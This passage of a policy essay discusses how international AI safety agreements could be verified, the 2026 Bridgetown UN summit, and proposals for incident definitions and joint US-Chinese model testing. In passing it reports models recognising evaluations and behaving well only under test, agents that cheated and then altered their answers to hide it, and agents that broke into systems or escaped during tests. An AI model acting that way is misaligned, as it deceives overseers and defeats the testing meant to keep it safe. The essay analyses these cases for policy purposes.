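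Finding a trusted examiner is harder. Beijing is unlikely to accept Britain's AI Security Institute as neutral, and Washington would not let a Chinese institute into OpenAI. Washington would also object to a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, because it opposes global governance structures. Mixed teams of American and Chinese evaluators could instead test each other's models under agreed procedures. The United States and Russia inspected each other's bases for years under their nuclear arms treaties without an international agency. However, every other country would have to rely on the American and Chinese evaluators' word.

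Open models make access easier but very uneven. American officials can download and examine a DeepSeek model without asking China, and the US government's AI testing centre published such an evaluation in September 2025. Chinese officials cannot do the same with OpenAI's best models. China would therefore gain more than the United States from a reciprocal right to inspect, which gives Washington another reason to refuse one.

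The remaining obstacle is protecting secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so no company will hand them to a rival government. Arms control has a partial solution. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment that could measure material from a nuclear warhead and show only whether it met agreed criteria, without revealing the design. Similarly, AI evaluators could run an agreed test in a secure room at the developer's site and take out only the score. Both sides would have to examine the equipment beforehand, because the host could tamper with it and the evaluators could use it to spy. The United States and Russia never reached the political agreement needed to put their warhead equipment into regular use.

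### What outsiders can check now

Some promises are much easier to check than others:

| Promise | Can outsiders check it today? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | Yes |
| Test a model before release | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
| Report serious incidents | Partly; victims may notice an attack, but an internal failure can stay hidden |
| Keep a model's score on a dangerous task below a limit | Partly; a good score does not prove that the ability is absent |
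| Stop or limit large training runs | Not reliably |

The fourth promise is difficult because a test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Another user may find a better way of asking, or give the model better tools. The model may also recognise the test and behave well only while it is being evaluated. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models a mixture of test and real-world transcripts, and the best model could tell them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people.

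Bengio told the Council that the agents in the summer's incidents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a model's own account of what it did. They need the complete record of its actions, which Delangue wanted companies to share. METR's investigation of the July attack shows that outsiders can reconstruct an incident when the company cooperates, but not that they could do so against the company's wishes.

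*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check compliance with a limit on training. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the developer's records. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build a large secret stock. The plan protects trade secrets fairly well, but it works only if the chips have suitable software and inspectors can find most of the chips.

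In their 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues considered a wider set of methods for data centres with thousands of advanced chips, combining security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources such as whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify an agreement with enough overlap between the methods that one failure would not ruin the system. But nobody had yet built or properly tested many of the technologies.

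Nuclear inspections are a useful comparison, though a less comforting one than Barrot may have intended. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights to another building in minutes. Nuclear inspectors also missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly because they concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem with undeclared data centres, with less physical evidence to follow.

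These limits weaken the case for a treaty capping AI capabilities now, because states could not be confident that others were obeying it. But they are a poor reason to reject binding rules on testing and incident reports, which outsiders can already partly check. Governments also enforce many laws without being able to detect every violation. Tax inspectors do not see every sale, but penalties and whistleblowers still deter many people from cheating.

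### The Bridgetown summit

Two months after the Council session, on 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. At its close, António Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply it alone.

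Guterres wanted governments to develop the framework within a year and set up "independent, credible oversight", according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. Reports of near misses are useful because an agent that staff stop just in time may reveal the same weakness as one that escapes.

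Neither report says whether the framework would be a treaty. The words "requirements" and "oversight" suggest something firmer than principles, but independent experts can also oversee a voluntary scheme. The ambiguity may help start talks, though governments would soon have to resolve it.

The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's summary, it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed that countries share regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs. These are mainly requests for money and equipment, and they create no duty for developers. They matter for verification because a country without computing power or trained evaluators can't check a company's claims for itself.

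Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, went further. When asked, she agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wanted the power to stop using a product to be a condition of buying it. A small country could write such a condition into its contracts without waiting for the UN. But the switch would not stop an agent attacking from servers abroad, and a company might decide the Barbadian market was too small to justify the trouble.

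Emmanuel Macron told the summit by video that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. This would make a voluntary text nearly compulsory for companies that want European customers. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call, which is more than the nine states and nine companies on the earlier Dutch list. But the Call's wording on outside evaluation is so loose that governments would have to tighten it before anyone could tell which companies to exclude.

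Guterres repeated his request in the Security Council the next day. According to Xinhua, he also said governments should make AI companies accountable, as they had done with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. These comparisons support binding rules, since countries do not leave the safety of new medicines to voluntary codes. But national regulators do most of the enforcement in all three fields, so the comparisons are also compatible with leaving oversight of OpenAI to American officials, provided those officials act.

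The reports of the summit and the debate do not name any Council member that backed or opposed the framework. France came closest to backing it, but the reported part of Macron's message promoted the Paris Call. Judging by the September speeches, Greece and Pakistan could support the idea fairly easily, since Greece had asked for rules and a monitoring body and Pakistan for open UN talks. China wanted a global framework under the UN but had not asked for independent oversight. Russia would probably insist that governments control the process. Kratsios's objection to new global structures seems to apply to the whole proposal.

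A year is very little time to reach such an agreement. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push. The deadline falls in the same week as the G20 summit in Manchester, where Britain hopes its own standards will be adopted. The two efforts could share definitions and tests. The G20 could get the main AI powers to agree, and the UN could open the result to all other countries. Guterres's framework needs the United States and China as much as Britain's plan does.

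### What would settle the dispute

An agreed definition of an AI incident would be the best early sign that common rules are possible. Governments would have to decide whether it includes near misses and escapes during internal tests, and how soon developers must report. They could test a draft against the July break-in and the Australian intrusion, and start again if it didn't cover both. If the United States, China and Britain all accepted a version that did, it would be precise enough to use as a voluntary standard at once and to put into law later.

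A successful joint test would do more to settle whether verification can work. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States did not ratify it for years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test on its territory. The two governments agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Better relations made this possible, but the experiment also gave officials real measurements to discuss.

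American and Chinese evaluators could begin with an open model that both can already download, so neither side would have to reveal anything. They would agree on a test of how much the model helps with making biological weapons, run it separately and compare the scores. If the scores differed widely, governments would know the science was not ready for a binding limit. If the scores matched, the evaluators would next test a closed model in a secure room. A refusal at that stage would show the obstacle was political.

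Companies' behaviour will also be evidence of whether voluntary standards work. Such standards would look much stronger if a leading developer delayed a release because it had failed an agreed test, even while a competitor went ahead with its own. If a company hid a serious incident that it had promised to report, it would be very hard to argue that promises are enough.
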